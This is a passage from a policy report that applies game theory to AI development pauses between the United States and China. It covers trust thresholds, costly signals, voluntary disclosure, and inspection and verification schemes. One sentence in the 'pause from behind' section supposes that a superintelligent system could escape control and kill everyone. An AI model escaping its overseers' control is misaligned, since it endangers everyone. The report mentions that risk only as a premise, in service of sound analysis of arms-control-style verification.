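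Fudenberg and Koh introduce doubt by supposing that each company is a reciprocator with probability *p* and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. The companies can then reach restraint in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other is a reciprocator, or both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof.

Going first is worthwhile if

*p* × *V*S(ω) + (1 − *p*) × *V*S(0) ≥ *V*R.

For a company with an agreed date, the temptation is to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the other is a reciprocator, waiting costs 1/*r* − *V*W(ω). If the other never stops, waiting saves *V*R − *V*S(0), or about 0.44. The company keeps the date if the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are at least [*V*R − *V*S(0)]/[1/*r* − *V*W(ω)]. (This formula applies when ω is at least β.)

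At equal visibility of ω = 0.5, these conditions produce three zones:

- **Low trust**, below about 9%. Neither route works, every equilibrium is a race that never stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust**, from about 9% to 17%. Stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because nobody will go first.
- **High trust**, above about 17%. Going first pays, so two reciprocators are unlikely to race forever. If each gives the other an even chance of being a reciprocator, the probability that they do is at most about 4%.

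Faster detection brings the reward for stopping first sooner, which lowers the trust a leader needs. But it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which raises the trust needed to keep an agreed date. If two companies each give the other an 8.3% chance of being a reciprocator, an agreed date can work while the detection rate ω is below about 0.43 per year. Between 0.43 and 1.79, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops first and they race to disaster. Above 1.79, stopping first is worthwhile. Better monitoring that cut the average detection delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only form of restraint available to them, and restraint would become possible again only when the delay fell below about seven months.

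With unequal visibility, the two effects apply to different sides, again by this report's own arithmetic. At ω = 1, the transparent side should stop first if it thinks there is at least a roughly 11% chance that the opaque side is a reciprocator. At ω = 10, the threshold is about 5%, and it stays at or above 4.7% even with instant visibility. The opaque side should never stop first, however much it trusts its rival.

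An agreed date works less well as the transparent side becomes easier to see. At ω = 1, the opaque side will keep the date if it gives the transparent side at least a 12% chance of being a reciprocator. At ω = 10 it needs 48%, because proof will come within weeks and it has little reason to trust the transparent side before then. The transparent side needs only about 7%, because it could wait decades for proof. A government that makes its own AI industry very easy to watch should therefore expect to stop first.

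### What these results depend on

The 11% threshold is low because the example assumes that AI is so dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the transparent side needs about a 25% chance that its rival will reciprocate. If the hazard is below 0.5, which is the rate at which development raises profits, a company prefers to continue even after its rival has stopped. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and being seen to stop achieves nothing. Someone who doubts that AI is this dangerous has no reason to accept the optimistic result.

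The case for stopping first also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh's main model assumes that it does. In an appendix, they consider danger that persists at the level the technology has reached, as it might if criminals could misuse existing systems. A company then weighs its profits only against the additional danger from going further. The hazard never rises in the worked example, so with persistent danger no company would ever stop. Real AI risk probably includes both kinds of danger, which makes the case for stopping first weaker than the example suggests.

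Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stops are permanent, because a company might find it very expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. This assumption fits a company that closes its research division better than one that leaves its chips idle for six months. A reversible stop is less risky, since a side can resume if its rival does not respond. But it is also less convincing, because the rival can't be sure it will last.

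*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies slow down, pause and restart. Disaster is possible only when the most capable AI is above a safety level that rises at a fixed speed, *g*, and restraint means advancing no faster than that level. Each company keeps its newest models hidden for a time *L* before release. A company that secretly develops at full speed, set to 1, builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and then keeps it. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if *L* is below some maximum.

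Some illustrative numbers, again not theirs, show how much the maximum delay can vary. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, α and β are as before, *r* is 0.3, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.20, companies can hide their models for about 4.5 years before restraint fails. At 0.15, the limit is about 14 months. Restraint fails at any delay if the hazard is below 0.125, and can survive any delay if it is 0.25 or higher. So once restarting is possible, detecting a breakout matters again unless the hazard is very high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

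The assumption that news of a stop is always true may be the hardest to defend when the rival is opaque. A closed state could shut down a well-known data centre in front of foreign reporters and move the work elsewhere. In the worked example, only a side that never intended to stop would want to fake a stop, since a reciprocator whose rival has stopped wants to stop too. The danger of racing would also make the transparent side easy to persuade. If the two sides were level, the transparent side would do better to stop than to race forever as long as it thought the report was at least 5% likely to be true.

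At a hazard below 0.5, however, any side could profit by faking a stop and continuing alone. Any side could also profit from a fake stop where restarting is possible and a lead is worth having, because the fake could keep the transparent side from resuming. The transparent side would then need to know, month after month, that its rival was still stopped. Whether it can know this depends on the breach detection rate, as in Gan's game.

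### Being seen as a way to commit

The idea that being observed can be an advantage is much older than these models. In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) trace it to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can raise its profits by fixing a large output before its competitor chooses, and to Thomas Schelling, who applied it to military conflict in 1960. They also survey a dispute about whether the idea holds when the second mover sees the first move imperfectly.

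Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through an example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader doesn't commit | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

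If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader does better by not committing, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader commits, the follower yields, and the leader gets 5. If the follower's information is only 99% accurate, a follower that is certain the leader will commit treats any contrary sign as a mistake and yields anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by not committing, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. If neither player chooses at random, the only equilibrium is the one where both get 4.

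The replies to Bagwell mostly dispute how much this matters. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium, involving some randomness, that stays close to full commitment when the noise is small. In Turocy's example, the leader in this equilibrium commits 99% of the time if the information is 99% accurate. The equilibrium exists as long as the accuracy is at least 75%, and at 75% the leader still gets 4.5, which includes half of what perfect visibility would add. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that a small cost of looking can be as damaging as noise, but the value of commitment returns if players are not perfectly rational.

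Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's objection is the most persuasive. Bagwell's result requires a follower so sure of what the leader will do that it ignores evidence. Real followers have some doubt about a leader's preferences or judgment, so they watch what it does, and the leader can influence them through what they see. Intelligence services, for example, treat a rival's conduct as uncertain.

Bagwell's problem also arises mainly where the leader would like to go back on its commitment once the follower has yielded, as with the payoff of 6 above. In a trust dilemma, a side that has stopped has no reason to start again if its rival has stopped too. Noise is therefore a serious threat to leadership in a prisoner's dilemma but a fairly minor one in a trust dilemma.

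The transparent side can lead because its rival can see it stop. An opaque government may be just as sincere, but it can stop without changing anyone's behaviour. It therefore can't lead in this way, though it has the advantage of going second. *Observability, Commitment and Flexibility*, which deals with firms choosing technologies, similarly finds that it is sometimes better to observe and sometimes better to be observed.

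### Pausing from behind

Fudenberg and Koh's worked example gives neither side a head start. A separate argument, known as "pause from behind", is that a side that is well behind should stop first. Suppose that the first side to build superintelligence will control the world, unless the system escapes control and kills everyone. A laggard with no chance of winning loses nothing by stopping, and stopping makes it more likely to survive if there is any chance that the leader will respond by proceeding more carefully. The leader can then pause as well, provided that it would notice the laggard restarting and could still win if both resumed.

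The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the laggard to trust the leader. But it works only if the laggard regards defeat as final, sees no benefit in having the second-best AI, and prefers life under the leader to a catastrophe. Few governments would hold all three views. A laggard might reasonably hope for a breakthrough, and even second-rate AI could be valuable to its economy and army.

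A small calculation, also made for this report, shows that the argument weakens quickly when the laggard still has some chance of winning. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if the race continues and 20% if both sides pause. The laggard has a 5% chance of winning if it races and none if it stops. If the laggard stops, there is a 10% chance that the leader stops too. Stopping is then better for the laggard only if surviving under the leader is worth at least 60% as much as winning.

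If the laggard is opaque and the leader would notice its stop only one time in ten, the chance that the leader responds falls to 1%. Stopping then makes sense for the laggard only if surviving under the leader is worth at least about 94% as much to it as winning. If China is both the laggard and the harder side to watch, it has good reason to pause only if it also lets the United States see the pause.

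## Models of mistrust, hidden strength and voluntary disclosure

A pause can collapse even when an opaque side keeps it faithfully, because the other side learns little from looking for cheating and finding none. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly breaking the pause, and its monitors then find nothing for a year. At the detection rates in the earlier example, the monitors had a 70% chance of finding a breakout if the rival was transparent and an 11% chance if it was opaque.

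Suppose there are 1,000 transparent rivals and 1,000 opaque ones, and in each group 300 cheat and 700 comply. Over a year, monitors catch about 210 of the transparent cheaters. The other 90 look just like the 700 that comply, so the chance that a transparent rival is cheating after a clean year is 90/790, or about 11%. Monitors catch only about 34 of the opaque cheaters, so the same chance for an opaque rival is 266/966, or about 28%. An opaque rival would need ten clean years to earn the trust that a transparent one earns in one.

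In the trust dilemma from the opening section, a side restrains only if it puts the chance that its rival is racing below one-third. If its estimate starts at 40%, it will fall below one-third after about three months without signs of racing from a transparent rival, but only after about 29 such months from an opaque one. Few governments would hold back for more than two years while they believed that racing was the better choice.

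Months in which monitors find nothing may not reassure a government at all if a complying rival could later start to cheat. Suppose the chance of that is 0.5% each month. If monitors keep finding nothing, the government's estimate of the probability that its rival is cheating drifts toward 0.5% divided by the monthly detection rate. The result is 5% for the transparent rival and 50% for the opaque one. A government that began at 30% would then become more suspicious of an opaque rival the longer it found nothing.

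### The security dilemma and costly signals

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) defines a security dilemma as a situation in which states with benign intentions compete for power to protect themselves, which makes other states less secure and leads them to compete too. A government that wrongly doubts its rival has paused AI training might restart its own training runs as a precaution, and the rival would then see the behaviour it had feared.

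Scholars disagree about how often states can escape mutual mistrust. Offensive realists think a state can almost never be confident of another's intentions and so has to assume the worst. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can build trust with costly signals, meaning actions that an untrustworthy state would not find worth taking. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

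Yoder and Haynes set out Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a trustworthy side | Payoff to an untrustworthy side |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

Each side knows whether it is trustworthy itself, but not whether the other is. In a single round, a trustworthy side cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy. Kydd adds an earlier round with different stakes, after which each side sees what the other did.

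Suppose each side sees only a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy side that cooperates in the first round to look trustworthy gives up an amount equal to the first-round stakes, whatever the other side does. In return, it has a 20% chance of gaining twice the second-round stakes by cheating in the second round, so pretending is worthwhile only if the first-round stakes are below 40% of the second-round stakes. A trustworthy side will risk cooperating as long as the first-round stakes are below about 67% of the second-round stakes. First-round cooperation at stakes between these limits therefore proves that a side is trustworthy.

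If trust, *t*, is below one-half, the stakes must lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Some range always exists, which is Kydd's reply to the offensive realists, but at 10% trust it runs only from 20% to 25%. Two governments that disagreed about the value of what was at stake could easily miss it. Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on laboratory subjects, who cooperated less often than predicted.

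The signal works only if the other side sees it. In this report's variation on the model, the transparent side sees the opaque side's first move only one time in ten, and both sides know whether it did. At 20% trust, the early stakes that separate trustworthy from untrustworthy types fall to between 4% and 7% of the later stakes. Two trustworthy sides then cooperate only one time in ten, because the transparent side usually has no more reason for trust than before. An opaque government that wants to reassure its rival should therefore choose something it can't easily fake or hide, such as dismantling a known data centre in front of foreign inspectors, even if a less visible concession would be a greater sacrifice.

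Yoder and Haynes credit Kydd with the idea that an open government can signal benign intentions by publicly committing to them before a domestic audience that would punish it for going back on them. A closed government has no such audience, but how it treats its own people can still reveal something about its intentions. When Mikhail Gorbachev freed dissidents in the late 1980s, Western governments became more willing to trust him.

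Openness reassures a rival only if the motives it reveals are reassuring. American officials' doubts about China may come partly from a lack of information. But Chinese officials who follow American politics can read that the administration intends to win the AI race, and they could distrust the United States for that reason.

### Preventive action and the value of ambiguity

Attacking a rival's data centres is a far more drastic precaution than restarting a training run. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that can invest in weapons that would greatly shift the balance of power. If a rival can see the decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state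 is investing.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why innocent states suffer. Suppose the transparent side would lose 10 from a successful secret breakout and 2 by launching a strike that reliably prevents it. It gains from striking if it thinks the chance of a breakout is above 20%. The opaque side wants to break out if it can avoid a strike, but not if a strike is certain.

If the opaque side never broke out, its rival would never strike, and the opaque side would gain by breaking out. If it always broke out, its rival would always strike. In the only equilibrium, the opaque side breaks out 20% of the time and the transparent side strikes some of the time. Because the transparent side can't tell when a breakout is under way, four out of five strikes hit an opponent that was keeping its promise. If a strike lowers the transparent side's payoff by only 1, nine out of ten do.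 Forms of sabotage that harm the attacker less, such as cyberattacks, would therefore make opacity more dangerous to an honest side.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to be less pessimistic. It considers states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and concludes that models in which states foresee those shifts predict too much war. However, the uncertainty it studies is about how power will shift in general, while a government worried about a secret AI project fears a particular shift that its rival has hidden.

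Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, explain why an honest opaque side with much to lose from suspicion might still refuse inspectors, even if they never made mistakes and cost almost nothing. In their model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that can try to acquire them. The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist that would attack only an unarmed opponent. The small power is probably normal but may be "crazy", for example because it would share its weapons with terrorists.

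If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to the opportunist, so it invests in weapons. Under complete ambiguity, it has less reason to invest, because doubt already gives it some protection and hidden weapons deter no one and are useful only if an attack comes anyway. An armed small power also keeps quiet, because the big power would take a sudden display of weapons as a sign that the small power was crazy. Baliga and Sjöström note that Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about weapons Iraq no longer had, because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

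Ambiguity can therefore benefit the big power too. If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power, including the opportunist, prefers ambiguity because it makes the small power much less likely to arm. If weapons are cheap, the small power is likely to invest anyway, and some opportunists would rather know whether the investment succeeded.

A country that was keeping an AI pause might similarly refuse inspectors because they could reveal that it has far fewer working chips than its rival believed and would take years to catch up. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) cites Kristin Lord, who wrote a book on the subject, as warning that information about military capabilities can expose weakness and encourage the strong to attack. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. But the comparison with Baliga and Sjöström's small power holds only if the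 rival would exploit the weakness, by coercion or by ending the pause. If both sides are in a trust dilemma and know it, the weaker one has much less to fear from inspectors.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Inspectors who confirmed a stop without measuring the stopped systems would avoid this problem. Another reason to confirm conduct without revealing capability is that rivals who know each other's capabilities may take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this effect. It deals with teams already racing, where restraint means spending effort on safety instead of speed.

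Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

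The first three rows below apply Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams at maximum enmity (*e* = 1), where losing is as bad as a disaster. The last row is this report's extension.

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster, µ = 1 | Chance of disaster, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |
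| The opaque team knows both, the transparent team only its own | 72% | 48% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if that capability is low. A weak team rarely wins unless its rival is weak too, so such risks seldom lead to disaster. Once both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. When enmity is at its highest, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the second team would gain by lowering its own safety level to overtake it. Close races are therefore dangerous even between two very capable teams.

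When rivals feel less enmity, public information can be safer than private information. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when both rivals' capabilities are public and 56% when both are private. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information applies most strongly to bitter rivals.

The one-sided case in the last row is the most dangerous. At the highest enmity, the model works like a sealed-bid auction in which each team's capability is its budget, its score is its bid, and its safety is the money left over. The opaque team knows the transparent team's capability and could beat any predictable score by a tiny margin, so the transparent team has to vary its safety unpredictably, mostly downward. With µ = 2 and a capability of 1, the transparent team picks a safety level between about 0.13 and 0.50, whereas it would choose 0.50 if its capability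 were secret.

The opaque team has the advantage here, winning safely 36% of the time compared with 17% for the transparent team. Each team wins safely 33% of the time when both capabilities are private and 29% when both are public. The transparent team would therefore gain more by hiding its own capability than by exposing its rival's, and hiding it would also do more to reduce the risk of disaster.

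This result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a side that leads by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ*k*)). They call δ the decisiveness of the race. When δ is zero, each side is equally likely to win, and when it is very high, even a tiny lead decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

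In the main illustration, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information if decisiveness is above 6 and safer if it is below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch by two opposing effects. States that discover they are close in the race cut safety sharply, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. The first effect weakens when a small lead is not decisive, because cutting corners then gains little even in a close race. When information is private, a state may still take risks because it wrongly believes it is behind.

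Their example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Soviet secrecy hid weakness, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but it provoked the arms build-up that Khrushchev wanted to discourage.

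Emery-Xu and colleagues always give both states the same kind of information. To see what one-sided secrecy could do in their model, suppose that the transparent side has a capability of 1, the opaque side has a capability of 1 or 0 with equal probability, enmity is at its highest, and decisiveness is 4. The example and its arithmetic are again this report's own.

| Opaque side's capability | Chance of disaster if both know it | Chance of disaster if only the opaque side knows it |
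|---|---|---|
| 1, level with the transparent side | 50% | 24% |
| 0, far behind | 15% | 23% |
| Average | 32% | 24% |

Secrecy reduces the danger in this example. A transparent side that can't tell whether its rival is even with it or far behind chooses a safety level of about 0.85. If it knew they were even, it would choose 0.5, and so would its rival. If it knew the rival was far behind, it would choose full safety, so secrecy does some harm in that case.

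The two extensions disagree because one assumes that any lead wins and the other that luck matters a good deal. It is hard to say which assumption fits AI better. Near the end of a race to build a system that can improve itself, even a small lead could decide the winner, and the main danger would then be the United States and China finding out that they were level. A lead would probably matter much less in a race for ordinary commercial and military uses, where the main danger is a state that exaggerates its rival's progress.

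Even the benefit of revealing a large gap is uncertain, since it depends on the weaker side giving up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the laggard is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave like those participants, telling a laggard how far behind it is could make it more reckless.

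Some agreements nevertheless require the sides to know the gap between them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is within a certain range. A leader facing an opaque laggard might not know whether it was offering too much or whether the pact could work.

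### When silence counts as bad news

An opaque side may come under pressure to disclose its conduct even if nobody forces it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981. If a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, buyers will assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide.

Suppose that during a pause a side may still be using anywhere from 0% to 10% of its computing power for forbidden development, with every level equally likely. It wants its rival's estimate to be as low as possible, and it can prove the true figure for free. If sides stayed silent whatever their level, the rival would estimate 5%, the average. Any side below 5% would therefore benefit from proving its figure. The rival would then infer that any silent side was above 5% and raise its estimate to 7.5%. Sides between 5% and 7.5% would then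 come forward too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a side at the full 10% had no reason to speak.

If the argument held, the transparent side would not need much access to its rival. It could ask for proof and treat silence as a confession. But the result depends on proof being cheap. Suppose that providing proof is as bad for a side as adding a certain number of percentage points to its rival's estimate:

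| Cost of proof, in percentage points | Sides that provide it | Rival's estimate of a silent side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All but the very worst | 10% |
| 1 | Those below 8% | 9% |
| 3 | Those below 4% | 7% |
| 5 or more | None | 5% |

If disclosure would lose it 5 points, even a side that has stopped completely prefers to stay silent, so the rival learns nothing from its silence. Much of that loss could come from inspectors learning military secrets, the risk that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

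Some sides may also be unable to prove their figure. If half of them can't, and the rival doesn't know which ones, then the sides that can will do so only if their figure is below about 5.9%. The rival's estimate for a silent side is also 5.9%, barely worse than the 5% it would assume if nobody could prove anything. If nine out of ten sides can't provide proof, the estimate is 5.1%.

AI restraint may be close to this last case, since a closed state could idle one data centre and move the work elsewhere. The argument works better for a private company that gets all its computing from a few cloud providers, since they could confirm how much it used. It also works better for capability than for conduct, but only for proving strength. A developer can prove that its model can solve a hard problem, but a poor test score doesn't prove that the model is weak, because the developer may have held it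 back.

Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that unravelling can fail even when proof is free and perfectly reliable. Grossman's argument depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. If revealing weapons always made an attack less likely, armed states would reveal them, states that stayed silent would look unarmed, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium. But a small power may look crazy if it shows its weapons and like an easy target if it shows it has none. Similarly, if an AI laggard proved that it had little computing power, the leader would worry less about a breakout but would also learn that it could safely end the pause.

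An honest opaque side and its rival would therefore both benefit from proof that covered conduct and little else. A device that showed chips were not training new models, without revealing what else they were doing, would reduce the loss from providing proof. In the example above, reducing that loss from 5 points to 3 brings forward the 40% of sides with the least to hide and raises the estimate for those that stay silent from 5% to 7%. The transparent side could help pay for such tools without disclosing any more about itself, and it would learn more from a rival that still refused to use them.

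## Models of inspection and its cost to the closed side

Inspectors can supply proof that an opaque side can't give by itself, but they can't be in every data centre every day. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a game that Dresher devised at RAND in 1962 for the same problem in arms control. An inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. In each period, the inspector decides whether to visit and the other side decides whether to break the agreement. A visit catches a breach only if both fall in the same period.

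The inspectors and the side they inspect each have to choose partly at random, because the other could exploit a predictable choice. If inspectors always came in March, the other side would cheat in April. If the other side never cheated, the inspectors would stop coming, and cheating would become safe. If it always cheated, they would always come, and it would do better to comply.

### How often inspectors need to visit

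Suppose, as in Gan's game, that complying is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and getting caught 1.0. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d* on average. The side complies if this is no more than 2.5, which requires

*d* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Gan's deterrence condition spreads this same chance over the response window. Because a visit can miss a breach, inspectors have to come more often than they would if every visit caught one. If a visit detects an existing breach 60% of the time, they need to visit in about 53% of periods.

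A period here is the time within which inspectors must find a breach for the discovery to be useful. With a 12-month response window, inspecting in 53% of periods means a visit about every 23 months. After two years of Gan's pause, when the window is down to 5.74 months, it means a visit about every 11 months.

Ordinary leaks also reduce the number of inspections needed. In the earlier example, leaks gave an 11% chance of exposing a breakout by the opaque side within 12 months, so visits in about 39% of periods would be enough to deter one. The transparent side needs no inspectors, because leaks alone deter it.

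### Why it can help to announce the rate

A visit rate of 32%, with visits that never miss, leaves the inspected side indifferent between complying and cheating. How often it actually cheats depends on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose that each visit costs the inspecting side 0.1. (These numbers are illustrative, not von Stengel's.)

| Inspecting side's payoff | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
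| Visit | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Don't visit | 2.5 | 0.6 |

A visit gains the inspecting side 0.3 if the rival is cheating and loses it 0.1 if not. The inspecting side is willing to randomize between visiting and not visiting only if the rival cheats 25% of the time, so that is the equilibrium rate of cheating. This rate doesn't depend on a caught cheater's payoff, so a heavier penalty would let inspectors visit less often but wouldn't make the rival cheat less. Cutting the cost of each visit from 0.1 to 0.02 would reduce the rate to 5%.

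Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate. In the example, if the inspector commits to visiting slightly more than 32% of the time, the rival does best by always complying. This raises the inspecting side's payoff from 2.03 to 2.47 and barely lowers the rival's. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, conclude that this kind of leadership naturally suits inspection. An inspector can announce its plan, whereas a side with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat.

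The inspector announces only the rate of visits and keeps the dates random. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that both sides can check. The promise is hard to keep because, once the rival complies, every visit looks like wasted money. A government that quietly cut back would return to the equilibrium with 25% cheating. A transparent side has an advantage here, because its rival can read the inspectorate's budget and see whether the visits continue.

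A treaty that fixes the number of visits creates another problem, because the inspected side can count them. In von Stengel's leadership game, it complies while visits remain and cheats once they have run out. Suppose that a breach takes a month, that a visit in that month is sure to find it, and that the treaty allows *m* visits in *n* = 12 months. His formula for the chance that the visits run out with at least a month to spare is

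C(*n* − 1, *m*) / Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* months out of *n*, and *b* is the loss from getting caught divided by the gain from succeeding, here 1.5/0.7.

| Visits allowed in the year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe month for cheating | 78% | 57% | 39% | 23% | 1.6% |

In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow proposed three inspections a year and Washington proposed seven. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and let a public randomising device decide when inspections happen. With a 32% chance of inspection each month, inspectors would make 3.8 visits a year on average, slightly fewer than under a quota of four, and a visit would be possible in any month. For a long AI pause, a frequency looks clearly better than a quota.

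### Penalties in place of visibility

If getting caught is worth *P* instead of 1.0, the minimum chance of discovery that deters cheating is 0.7/(3.2 − *P*). A sanction that reduces *P* to zero lowers this minimum to 22%, so inspectors who find a breach 60% of the time need to visit in about 36% of periods instead of 53%.

| Payoff from getting caught | Chance of discovery needed | Periods with a visit |
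|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (back to the race) | 32% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 43% |
| 0 | 22% | 36% |
| −3 | 11% | 19% |

In the last row, penalties replace visits entirely. Ordinary leaks already give an 11% chance of exposing the opaque side, so a payoff of −3 would deter it without any visits. But that requires a penalty of 4 on top of a return to the race, which is as large as the value Gan assigns to strategic control of the future and far larger than any trade sanction. Penalties can replace some visits, but a government that saw AI as the key to world power would still need to be inspected.

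*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states the same principle without the arithmetic. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants an agreement that makes cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib say they think China will never accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would throttle China, in order to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat is aimed more at refusal than at cheating, but it could deter both. If the restrictions applied whenever China raced, they would lower its payoff from rejecting the deal and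 from getting caught cheating.

One objection is that the threat may be losing its force. China was trying to build its own AI supply chain long before the United States restricted chip sales, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, and has signalled that it will make customers keep using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Each year of progress on that supply chain reduces the harm a cut-off would do. A broader trade threat would stay effective longer but would also hurt the country making it. Fear of disrupting trade was already reshaping American chip export policy in 2025, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025).

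If imposing the sanction lowers the inspecting side's payoff by 0.2, that side gains less from catching a cheater, and without a binding commitment to visit, equilibrium cheating rises from 25% to 50%. Restrictions already in force also can't be used as a new threat, so a government that imposes trade restrictions to get an agreement signed has to lift them afterwards if it wants to use them against a breach.

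### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In the models so far, visits do not harm the inspected side. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such harm is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The first state can accept monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect, but what the monitors see may also help the watching state if the two later fight or race.

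A deal therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating but is safe enough that the watching state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring reveals only compliance, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring need not be perfect. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain why states fail to agree. They fail when the watching state can't credibly promise not to exploit the other secrets it learns.

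Some invented numbers for the opaque side, on the same scale of payoffs, show how the two requirements can squeeze out a deal:

| Access to the opaque side | Chance of finding a breakout | Watching side's payoff from racing with what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.0 |
| Declared data centres only | 40% | 1.6 |
| Anywhere at any time | 80% | 2.8 |

Deterrence requires at least 32% in the second column, and safety requires no more than 2.5, the value of the pause, in the third. Only access to declared data centres meets both requirements. If those data centres also hosted military work, and letting inspectors see it raised the third-column figure from 1.6 to 2.6, no level of access would meet both requirements.

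Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who could rule out a weapons programme would also have learned how to kill him, at a time when the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman reject the common explanation, close to Baliga and Sjöström's reading, that he maintained doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, and cite captured recordings in which he and his officials discussed whether inspections threatened the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

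Only one state can arm in the model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that its main results hold when both can. Their historical evidence, from three periods, is less conclusive than their proofs. It can show that negotiators often worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that they would have reached a deal without that worry.

### Equal rights and unequal losses

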